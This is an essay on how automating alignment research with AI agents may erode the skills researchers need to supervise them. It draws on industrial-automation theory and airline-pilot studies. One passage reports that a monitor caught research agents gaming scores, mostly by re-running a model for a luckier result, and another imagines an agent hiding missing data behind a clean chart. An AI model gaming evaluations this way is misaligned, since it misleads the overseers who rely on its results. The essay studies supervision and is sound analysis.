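# What automation in other skilled professions suggests about skill loss among alignment researchers

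## What does deskilling mean, and how much alignment research is already automated?

Deskilling is any loss of human skill that follows from handing work to a machine. It is a familiar side effect of automation, as when satellite navigation eroded people's ability to find their own way. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila gives this example in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), and adds that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation as well. People whose jobs consist largely of such work therefore have some reason to ask which skills they will lose and whether the loss matters.

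Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and how to find out whether they do. AI systems now do a good deal of this research. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as coding, running experiments and analysis, over many steps with little human input. People who hand work to an agent have to supervise it, which means directing it, judging its output and correcting it when it is wrong. But supervision may draw on skills that people keep only by doing the work themselves, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about industrial control rooms in 1983.

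### What alignment researchers do

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to cave to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The researcher first has to frame the question by deciding what counts as caving, before measuring anything, because a model that changes its answer in response to a good argument is behaving well.

Next, the researcher designs an experiment and its controls. They might ask the model the same factual questions with and without a user's wrong opinion attached, train it to resist such opinions, and test it again. The result would mean little without controls that test whether training made the model stubborn about everything or worse at answering questions.

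Somebody must also write and debug the code that trains the model, sends it the questions and scores its replies. A small bug in this code can produce a false finding. For example, a scoring program that searches for the word "no" will count "no, you're right" as resistance. Researchers usually catch such bugs by reading raw model outputs, often hundreds of transcripts. This is slow, but it also reveals things that an average score hides. Analysing the results includes checking whether the difference between two models is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model. Finally, the researcher has to judge what the results show, such as whether the model has stopped deferring to users or has learned to recognise this particular test.

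In practice, the tasks overlap. Researchers often discover that they framed the question badly while reading transcripts, or learn how a model behaves while debugging. This is one reason to be careful about automating any single task as though it were separate from the others.

### The picture in August 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude, the company's own AI model, in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and believed it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some respondents may have taken that phrase to mean no checking and others light checking, but the interviewees also described delegating selectively. They handed over work that was easy to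 verify, dull or low-stakes, and kept design decisions and anything that called for "taste".

Some Anthropic staff already worried about their skills. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves a lot of reading that doesn't help solve the problem but builds up a picture of how the system works, and that using Claude removes that reading. Another worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about how that loss would affect their ability to use AI safely. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes coding skills that may decline as people use it. Other staff were relaxed. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but expected it to return if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was.

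All of these findings are self-reports from Anthropic staff about their own company's product. The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to volunteer. Technical workers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 of them and warned readers against taking the answers at face value, because people in its own early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. (METR's own employees, who knew about that experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.) People who misjudge their speed could just as easily misjudge their skills, in either direction, and Anthropic's study did not test what staff could still do without Claude. The study is also dated, since much stronger models have replaced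 Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the company's best at the time.

### What research agents do in late 2026

Coding has been automated the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Debugging is being automated too. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. In about two hours, Claude traced the crash to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

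Agents can also run whole experiments if someone has set the goal and the scoring method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most telling demonstration for alignment research. It tested whether agents could reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. For up to 48 hours, the agents surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. As a baseline, 28 researchers who had published on these faults each spent up to eight hours developing their own ideas. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which the researchers offered ideas.

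The contest favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. This objection applies less to the finding that agents starting from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents choosing their own direction. On problems of this type, having a human supply a promising idea seems to have helped little.

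People were instead responsible for the testing. They chose the benchmarks, reading roughly 25 raw examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each one. They also designed the controls, including a benchmark that the agents never saw and a check that training had not badly damaged the model's general abilities. Some of the supervision was automated. A monitor built on Claude read the agents' work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, the agent had re-run the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. This would fool a researcher who had lost the habit of checking how much scores vary between runs.

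An earlier project at the company reached much the same limit. Agents there worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, or tests of what a model does. Agents are still poor at this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

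Framing questions, designing tests and judging results therefore still depend on people more than the rest of the work does, but models are improving at these tasks too. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 points where its researchers had taken a wrong path. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Using only cases where the researcher had chosen badly favours the models, but it does less to explain the improvement from one model to the next.

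By contrast, the obstacle to reading raw outputs is volume. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have turned to building tools that monitor the agents for them. A researcher in that position may be able to read a transcript closely but hardly ever do it.

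The best outside evidence of how much all this speeds up the work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgment.

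According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the assessment, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported early signs that it soon might. The assessment is indirect evidence about alignment researchers, because it covers model development in general and measures the pace of progress, not anyone's skills. But it does make the 2025 survey look dated. Staff in that survey described an assistant whose work they mostly checked, whereas by autumn 2026 AI was probably the main reason the company's research had sped up.

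### Skill decay, unformed skill and obsolete skill

Deskilling covers three rather different things, and much of the disagreement among Anthropic's staff comes from running them together.

Skill decay is the weakening of a skill that a person has stopped practising. For example, a researcher who used to read a few hundred transcripts a week might switch to reading an agent's summaries of them. On returning to the raw transcripts after a year or two, they might miss an odd phrase that they would once have taken as a sign that the model had recognised the test.

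An unformed skill is one that a person never acquires because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A newcomer whose agents have repaired every failed training run may never learn what a healthy run looks like. Having never had the skill, the newcomer can't notice its absence by comparison with their own earlier ability. One senior engineer in the 2025 survey felt safe using Claude because years of doing things the hard way had taught them what a right answer looks like, and said that a younger colleague would need deliberate effort to get there. There may also be fewer junior engineers, since Wilmers et al. report that Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

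A skill is obsolete when nothing people still have to do depends on it, so losing it does little harm. Remembering the commands that draw a chart is a plausible example, and one of the surveyed engineers said they had lost their chart-making skills without regret. A researcher still has to notice when a chart's axis exaggerates a small difference, but can do that without remembering the commands.

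Whether a skill is obsolete depends on what work people still do. The argument that coding will never go back to the way it was may well be right, and if so, nobody will need to write code by hand for its own sake. But it doesn't show that people can judge an agent's code without ever having written any. If they can't, they still use the skill when they review code, even if they rarely write it.

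### Unassisted and joint performance

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task with the automation switched off, and joint performance is how well the person and the automation do it together. One can fall while the other rises.

Suppose a researcher checking experiments by hand catches 70 of every 100 errors. After two years of working with an agent that catches 90, the researcher is out of practice and would catch only 50 alone. Together they catch 95, because the agent finds 90 and the researcher finds half of the remaining 10. The researcher's unassisted performance has fallen from 70 to 50, even though the number of errors caught has risen from 70 to 95. A researcher who had kept the old skill would have brought the total to 97, but hardly anyone would notice the difference.

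On an unfamiliar type of experiment, the same agent might catch only 40 of the 100 errors. The out-of-practice researcher finds half of the other 60, so the pair catches 70, the same number the researcher once caught alone. With the old skill intact, the pair would have caught 82. In general, if the agent catches a share *a* of the errors and the person catches a share *h* of the rest, the pair catches *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, so a given drop in *h* lowers the pair's share more when the agent is weaker. This formula is optimistic because it assumes that people check as carefully beside an agent as they would alone, and that the errors an agent misses are no harder for a person to see than the others.

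Most measurements of AI in research capture how well people and AI perform together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how well any of them would have done alone. Evidence of how people perform without AI may become scarcer, since METR expects experiments that withhold it to grow more expensive as working without it takes more extra effort. Experiments on learning with AI assistants do test people afterwards without help, but mostly on simpler tasks than METR's.

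Good joint performance on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a researcher could catch an agent's mistakes on a new one, and new problems matter a great deal in alignment research. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because they could use a benchmark to check whether a fix worked. Where no benchmark exists, flawed human judgment can let an agent's errors pass undetected. Researchers can safely lose many skills to their agents, perhaps most of the ones they now use in a working week. Which losses would leave them unable to supervise the work?

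## Why can automation leave people less able to supervise it?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators of automated industrial plants, such as nuclear power stations, can lose the skills needed to supervise those plants. Some of her examples come from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a measure whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Her five-page paper reports no experiment of its own. Its argument is a chain of premises, some of which later work supports better than others.

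### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to, so the operators keep the rest, and nobody has asked whether those remaining tasks make a sensible job. In much the same way, alignment researchers have been left to frame questions and judge results.

When a plant is automated, operators are left to watch for signs that the automation has gone wrong and to take over by hand when it does. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot the target, correct and overshoot again. This fine control weakens with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now handle the plant like a beginner. Takeovers also usually happen when something is already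 wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

Clumsy corrections also make the fault harder to find. Suppose an out-of-practice researcher steps in to fix a failed training run, changes a setting and sees the score drop further. The original fault may be getting worse, or the researcher may have added a second one.

Barry Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared these predictions with later accidents in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). One of the closest matches was an accident on a cruise ship. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply under its automated navigation system, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings larger, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt.

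This is almost exactly the overshooting that Bainbridge described, but it is weak evidence of skill decay. Before leaving the bridge, the captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea conditions and raised the limit on the ship's steering, and the mate didn't know about either setting. Strauch's account gives no evidence that the mate had ever steered better. The accident more closely fits another of Bainbridge's points, that operators need time to understand what a process is doing. In manually run plants, they sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that understanding, however skilled they are. To show skill decay, researchers have to test people with the automation off, as they later did with airline pilots.

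### Skills that the next generation never had

To deal with an unfamiliar fault, people need to know how the process works. Bainbridge argued that they develop this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked, and that the less they use it, the harder it is to recall. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because without practical exercises people understand little of it and don't remember it when they need it.

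Bainbridge's point about recall concerns people losing skills, whereas her point about learning concerns people never developing them, which may be the more serious problem. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a trial of new automation with veteran supervisors will overestimate how well their successors can supervise it. The senior engineer at Anthropic who felt safe using Claude resembles one of these first operators. A laboratory could supervise its agents well for years and then lose the ability through ordinary staff turnover, even if no individual's skills declined.

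Bainbridge cited no study for this warning, and it is hard to test because doing so means comparing generations of workers who also differ in other ways. The warning implies that calling in a senior colleague will eventually stop helping, since the colleague will be out of practice too. Strauch found an example in the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. For more than 17 hours, controllers thought the alarms came from a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They twice ran the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. They had asked their supervisors for help, but the supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Simulator training had become so routine that it had not prepared the controllers for an unfamiliar case.

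A helpful display might make the problem worse. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from information presented so well that they didn't have to think about it. Her concern was speculative, but it applies fairly well to a researcher who reads an agent's tidy summary of 300 transcripts.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for something that rarely happens, according to vigilance experiments from around 1950 that Bainbridge cited. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

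Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine while cruising at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered harder and harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots recovered and landed. Bainbridge had warned that automatic systems can camouflage failures in this way, and argued that they should fail obviously. A research agent could similarly hide a fault by dropping every model response that its scoring program can't read. The chart would look clean, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect that, say, a third of the data was missing.

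People may stop looking for visible signs of a fault because an automated system has usually been right. This reduced checking is called automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It occurred in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A researcher who supervises a dozen agents while writing a paper is working under these conditions. They might miss a bad run even if they are able to recognise one, so keeping up their skills would not be enough to prevent this.

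People who hand over a task can also lose track of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley calls this a loss of situation awareness. Endsley's 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. People with low awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

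Which tasks people hand over also seems to matter. Endsley summarised research on different levels of automation and reported that, under normal conditions, people did better when a machine carried out their decisions but worse when it helped them come up with a strategy. They recovered most slowly from failures when they had queued up tasks in advance. An alignment researcher who leaves experiments queued overnight may be in a similar position, although they will usually have much longer to recover.

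The wider evidence is mixed. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation went with better performance on routine work, but with lower awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same pattern among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so we should not expect to deduce how people will perform in complex systems from data on simple ones. Alignment research looks more like the complex case. The laboratory effect is a good reason to check whether researchers lose awareness, but it is weak evidence of how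 much they will lose.

### Checking decisions that are better than one's own

Bainbridge's most troubling argument is that someone supervising a computer that outperforms them "has been given an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than the person and considers more factors, the person can't check each decision as it is made, and can at best judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should be good enough to decide which results to accept.

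Bainbridge's argument seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people could still test the agents' methods even though the best of those methods beat the human ideas. The argument is much stronger where checking takes the same judgment as doing the work, for example when a researcher has to decide whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has just become better at it. Her proposed solution was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow. She admitted this may be less efficient, and a laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

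### Objections to this way of thinking

A system can be safer overall even if automation leaves people less able to supervise it. Automation has spread through aviation and heavy industry since 1983, and accidents have become rarer. Strauch notes that the United States used to have two or three major airline accidents a year, but when he wrote, its latest fatal jet crash had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. He chose the accidents he studied because they fit Bainbridge's predictions, so they show that the failures she described do happen, but not how often.

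Another objection is that "complacency" and "lost awareness" explain nothing. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues this in *The danger of losing situation awareness*. Investigators say that a crew lost awareness because it was complacent, then cite the lost awareness as evidence of complacency. To Dekker, such a verdict shows only that the investigators now know more than the crew did then. This is a fair complaint about many accident reports, but it has less force against experiments that measure awareness or checking separately from the outcome. A laboratory experiment could, for instance, count how many transcripts a researcher opens, whether or not anything goes wrong. A published reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, defends the idea of awareness but attributes its loss to whole systems rather than individuals. On that view, a researcher who reads few transcripts is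 not necessarily a problem if colleagues and monitoring tools together cover the gap.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the whole field in which Bainbridge's paper became a classic. They argue that human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treats people as unreliable components and tries to fix them through training, procedures, design and automation. They think people keep imperfect systems running by varying what they do. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new monitoring system for heart surgery. The teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure unless they went through an elaborate set-up, which they had devised themselves, before each operation. Hollnagel and Dekker do not compare how often such improvisation saves a system with how often it causes a failure, so their case for it is incomplete.

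They also identify an assumption that Bainbridge didn't discuss explicitly, that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. Tasks in alignment research overlap, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Doubting it strengthens her argument more than it weakens it.

### When the argument applies

Bainbridge thought the right remedy depended largely on how quickly and how often the automation failed, how complex and variable the process was, and how easily and cheaply people could shut it down. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. Failures that take only seconds, as in certain nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response. If no one can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the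 plant should not be built. Aircraft are a difficult case because nobody can shut them down in flight. If a failure is fast but leaves people time to react, crews can gain more time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic.

Bainbridge's point about operators having to take over suddenly applies poorly to alignment research, because researchers can stop most experiments without much harm. She noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But her premises about knowledge don't depend on speed, since someone who never learned what a healthy training run looks like won't learn it by studying a bad one for a week.

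### How much practice is left?

An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice. Bainbridge therefore called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. She suggested some hands-on work in every shift or, if that isn't possible, time on a simulator.

Automation can greatly reduce a researcher's practice at diagnosing failures. Suppose a researcher runs 500 experiments a year by hand and one in five goes wrong, leaving 100 failures to diagnose. The other 400 teach the researcher what normal results look like. Agents then take over and run 10,000 experiments a year, of which only 1 in 500 needs a human diagnosis. The researcher now diagnoses 20 failures a year, or about one every two and a half weeks.

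In general, the number of occasions is the number of experiments multiplied by the share that needs a person.

| Share needing human diagnosis | 2,000 experiments a year | 10,000 experiments a year | 100,000 experiments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |

More reliable agents do not always leave researchers with less practice, since the number of experiments may grow as fast as reliability. At a failure rate of 1 in 500, running 50,000 experiments a year would bring the researcher back to 100 diagnoses. But if the failure rate falls to 1 in 5,000 and the agents still run 10,000 experiments, the researcher gets only two real cases a year. Someone would have to arrange another 98 to restore the old amount of practice, which illustrates Bainbridge's final irony. These figures also overstate the practice, because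 a team of four would have to share the cases, and 20 failures with the same cause may teach only one lesson.

On the other hand, some cases can provide much more practice than others. The agents will have fixed the easy failures themselves, leaving the harder ones to people. If each takes two days, 20 of them fill 40 working days, which is a lot of practice for an expert but might do much less for a newcomer who has never seen the easy ones. Bainbridge made the related point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

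All of this assumes that the researcher notices the failures. An unnoticed failure gives no practice, because nobody tries to diagnose it. Suppose the researcher at first spots 16 of the 20 failures. With less practice than before, they get worse at spotting them, and a few years later they spot only eight. The agents are just as reliable as before, but the researcher now records half as many failures, which looks to them like evidence that the agents have improved and need less checking.

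## Which skills did airline pilots lose, and which did they keep?

Airline pilots are probably the best-studied case of skill loss under automation, because researchers can put them in a simulator, switch the automation off and grade what they do. Most can still steer an aircraft by hand, although long-haul pilots do it less precisely than colleagues who land more often. Pilots have much more trouble keeping track of where they are in a flight and working out which instrument to trust.

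### What the automation took over

A pilot flying on instruments without automation scans the dials, decides how to move the controls, moves them and scans again. The flight director works out the necessary control movements in the pilot's place and displays them as crossbars to follow. The autopilot makes the movements itself, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. When pilots say they fly by hand, they may only mean they have turned off the autopilot and are following the flight director.

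The flight management computer takes over navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a list of waypoints, along with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position and, at each waypoint, directs it to the next. Without the computer, pilots have to tune in one radio beacon after another and keep checking a chart to see what comes next. Another system detects equipment failures, alerts the pilots and often recommends a remedy.

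Pilots are supposed to check the computer's navigation as it happens, for instance by making their own rough estimate of when to begin the descent. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) therefore expected pilots who follow along with the computer to keep more of their navigation skills than those who program it and forget about it, because only the first group still gets some practice.

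### Four months without practice

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA by Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), describes what is evidently the same experiment, based on an earlier report. The participants were 26 undergraduates, though later accounts call them pilots. They took four hours of classes on flying, then flew the same 50-minute mission in a simulator either five or ten times. About four months later, they flew it again.

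The students had forgotten a good deal of procedure, such as which steps to take and in what order. The experimenters measured the loss as the number of extra errors divided by the number of possible errors, which came to 20% for the group with five sessions and 17% for the group with ten. The losses were larger, at 28% and 21%, for procedures that the students carried out without having to fly the aircraft at the same time. The students retained their control skills better. The ten-session group had become measurably worse only at holding airspeed, and the five-session group at holding airspeed, altitude and bank. Both groups regained their control skills within four sessions, which is not especially quick for the group that had only five originally.

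Gardlin and Sitterley argued that how well a skill lasts depends mainly on how well the task is organised in space and time. They rejected the usual division into motor skills that last and cognitive skills that fade. A drifting needle shows a pilot which way to correct, but there may be nothing to prompt a step in a memorised procedure. On this view, a well-organised procedure should last too.

The evidence that procedural skills fade faster than control skills is mixed. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill-retention research, describes a 1978 experiment in which people learned an 83-step industrial painting process and showed no significant loss after 70 days. The review also quotes a 1976 literature survey that agreed with Gardlin and Sitterley. But when Sitterley and a colleague tested people on simulated spaceflight, procedures deteriorated strongly after one month without practice,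 while control declined only moderately until three months had passed. Procedures therefore do seem to fade faster than control in flying, but the cause is less certain. The cause matters for professions that involve no steering, because "cognitive skill" covers almost everything their members do. If organisation determines how long a skill lasts, some of their skills should last much longer than others.

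Lost flying skills can also come back quickly. Gawron cites a 1971 study in which commercial pilots whose skills had declined regained proficiency after 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. But this retraining has to happen before the skills are needed, because a pilot has no time for it when the autopilot disconnects.

### Sixteen pilots with the automation off

Modern airline pilots still fly, so a four-month break is a poor model of their situation. Casner and colleagues instead tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator into Memphis, an airport most had never used, with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot sat beside them and followed their instructions but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

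The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. With both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed from their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities on the way in. During the approach, one pilot drifted out of the radio beam for sideways guidance to the runway, and two drifted out of the beam for vertical guidance. Yet only two of the 16 said they practised flying this way even sometimes. They had more trouble with speed. In one of the hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets during the hurried climb that follows an abandoned landing.

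Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. They had all learned to do this early in their careers but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Setting the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
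| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |

Forty-four percent of the pilots misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway has to give up the landing and climb away. Only one of the 16 navigated without any significant error. Nearly all of them could still use the old equipment to tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they failed to keep checking where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it.

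The experimenters also secretly disabled the alerts that would normally flag false instrument readings, then introduced such readings. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, five pilots never checked it against the others, and 12 followed it more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude. Six followed a faulty heading indicator off course.

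In the last test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots trusted the readings until they set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing their lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. When the warning first sounded, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Trusting the readings was partly excusable because there was no correct one to find, and 15 of the 16 pilots eventually diagnosed the problem.

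The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the automation was flying, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56, where 1 is a perfect relationship) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Mind wandering was not significantly related to errors in hand control. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does and lose them by thinking about something else.

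This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 16 pilots, a measured correlation of .56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .1 to .8. A pilot whose mind wanders could also make a navigation error in that moment without having lost any skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to track pilots' attention over months or years and test their skills at the end.

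The experiment also has a more basic limitation, which is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began to fly automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group that had never flown them. Pilots in the 1970s may have misjudged missed approach points too. The pilots were volunteers, who may be more confident in their flying than most. The alerts were disabled and the colleague in the next seat was unhelpful, so conditions were harsher than pilots normally face when flying unassisted. The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots can be much better at steering than at navigating or diagnosing faults, but weaker evidence that automation caused the gap.

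### How well did hand control survive?

In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, following the radio beams without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the beams less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

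*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had made only about three landings in the past month, compared with the first officers' 17. Licensing rules allow pilots to stray from the landing beam by no more than one dot on the cockpit display. Seven captains and two first officers broke this limit. On a measure of average error, the captains were more than twice as far off as the first officers.

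The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had focused on decisions rather than hand-flying. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap. The larger study partly addresses this by including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets, so it could compare pilots of the same rank.

These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things as errors. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues measured every deviation. In Haslbeck's experiment, the captains' largest drift to the right averaged 0.65 of a dot and the first officers' 0.30, both of which Casner would have scored as perfect. Casner and colleagues also had no short-haul group to compare the 747 pilots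 with, so they could not have found this gap even with a finer measure. Most likely, hand control becomes less precise without practice but usually remains good enough to land the aircraft. About a quarter of the long-haul captains, however, could no longer fly well enough by hand to pass a licensing test.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported worse results. Thirty US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and an examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence. Average grades ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs down to less than 2.4 for holding, which means circling in a set pattern while waiting to land. Before the test, none of the pilots disagreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument landing and a missed approach without automation. Although 79% agreed that their basic instrument skills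 had declined over time, the pilots seem to have underestimated how much.

Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who mostly fly long routes, and pilots of narrow-body aircraft. This conflicts with Haslbeck and Hoermann, whose study deserves more weight on this point because Gillen compared 12 pilots with 18 on a coarse five-point scale. The lowest grades in Gillen's study were for holding, which depends heavily on knowing where the aircraft is, so they may partly reflect the weakness in navigation that Casner found.

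A more recent analysis of one large airline's data found that 25–30% of its pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a conference talk by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani. This is poor technique, but the landings that followed did not necessarily count as bad ones. Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the aircraft's computer assistance switched off. Advani says this is not unique, but one instructor's story can't show how common it is. These findings look more like the loss of precision that Haslbeck measured than the crisis in the report's title.

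### Air France 447

People who worry about pilots' skills often cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, describes what happened. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain rested. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and, in less than a minute, left the range in which it could fly safely. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew never recognised the stall.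 The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.
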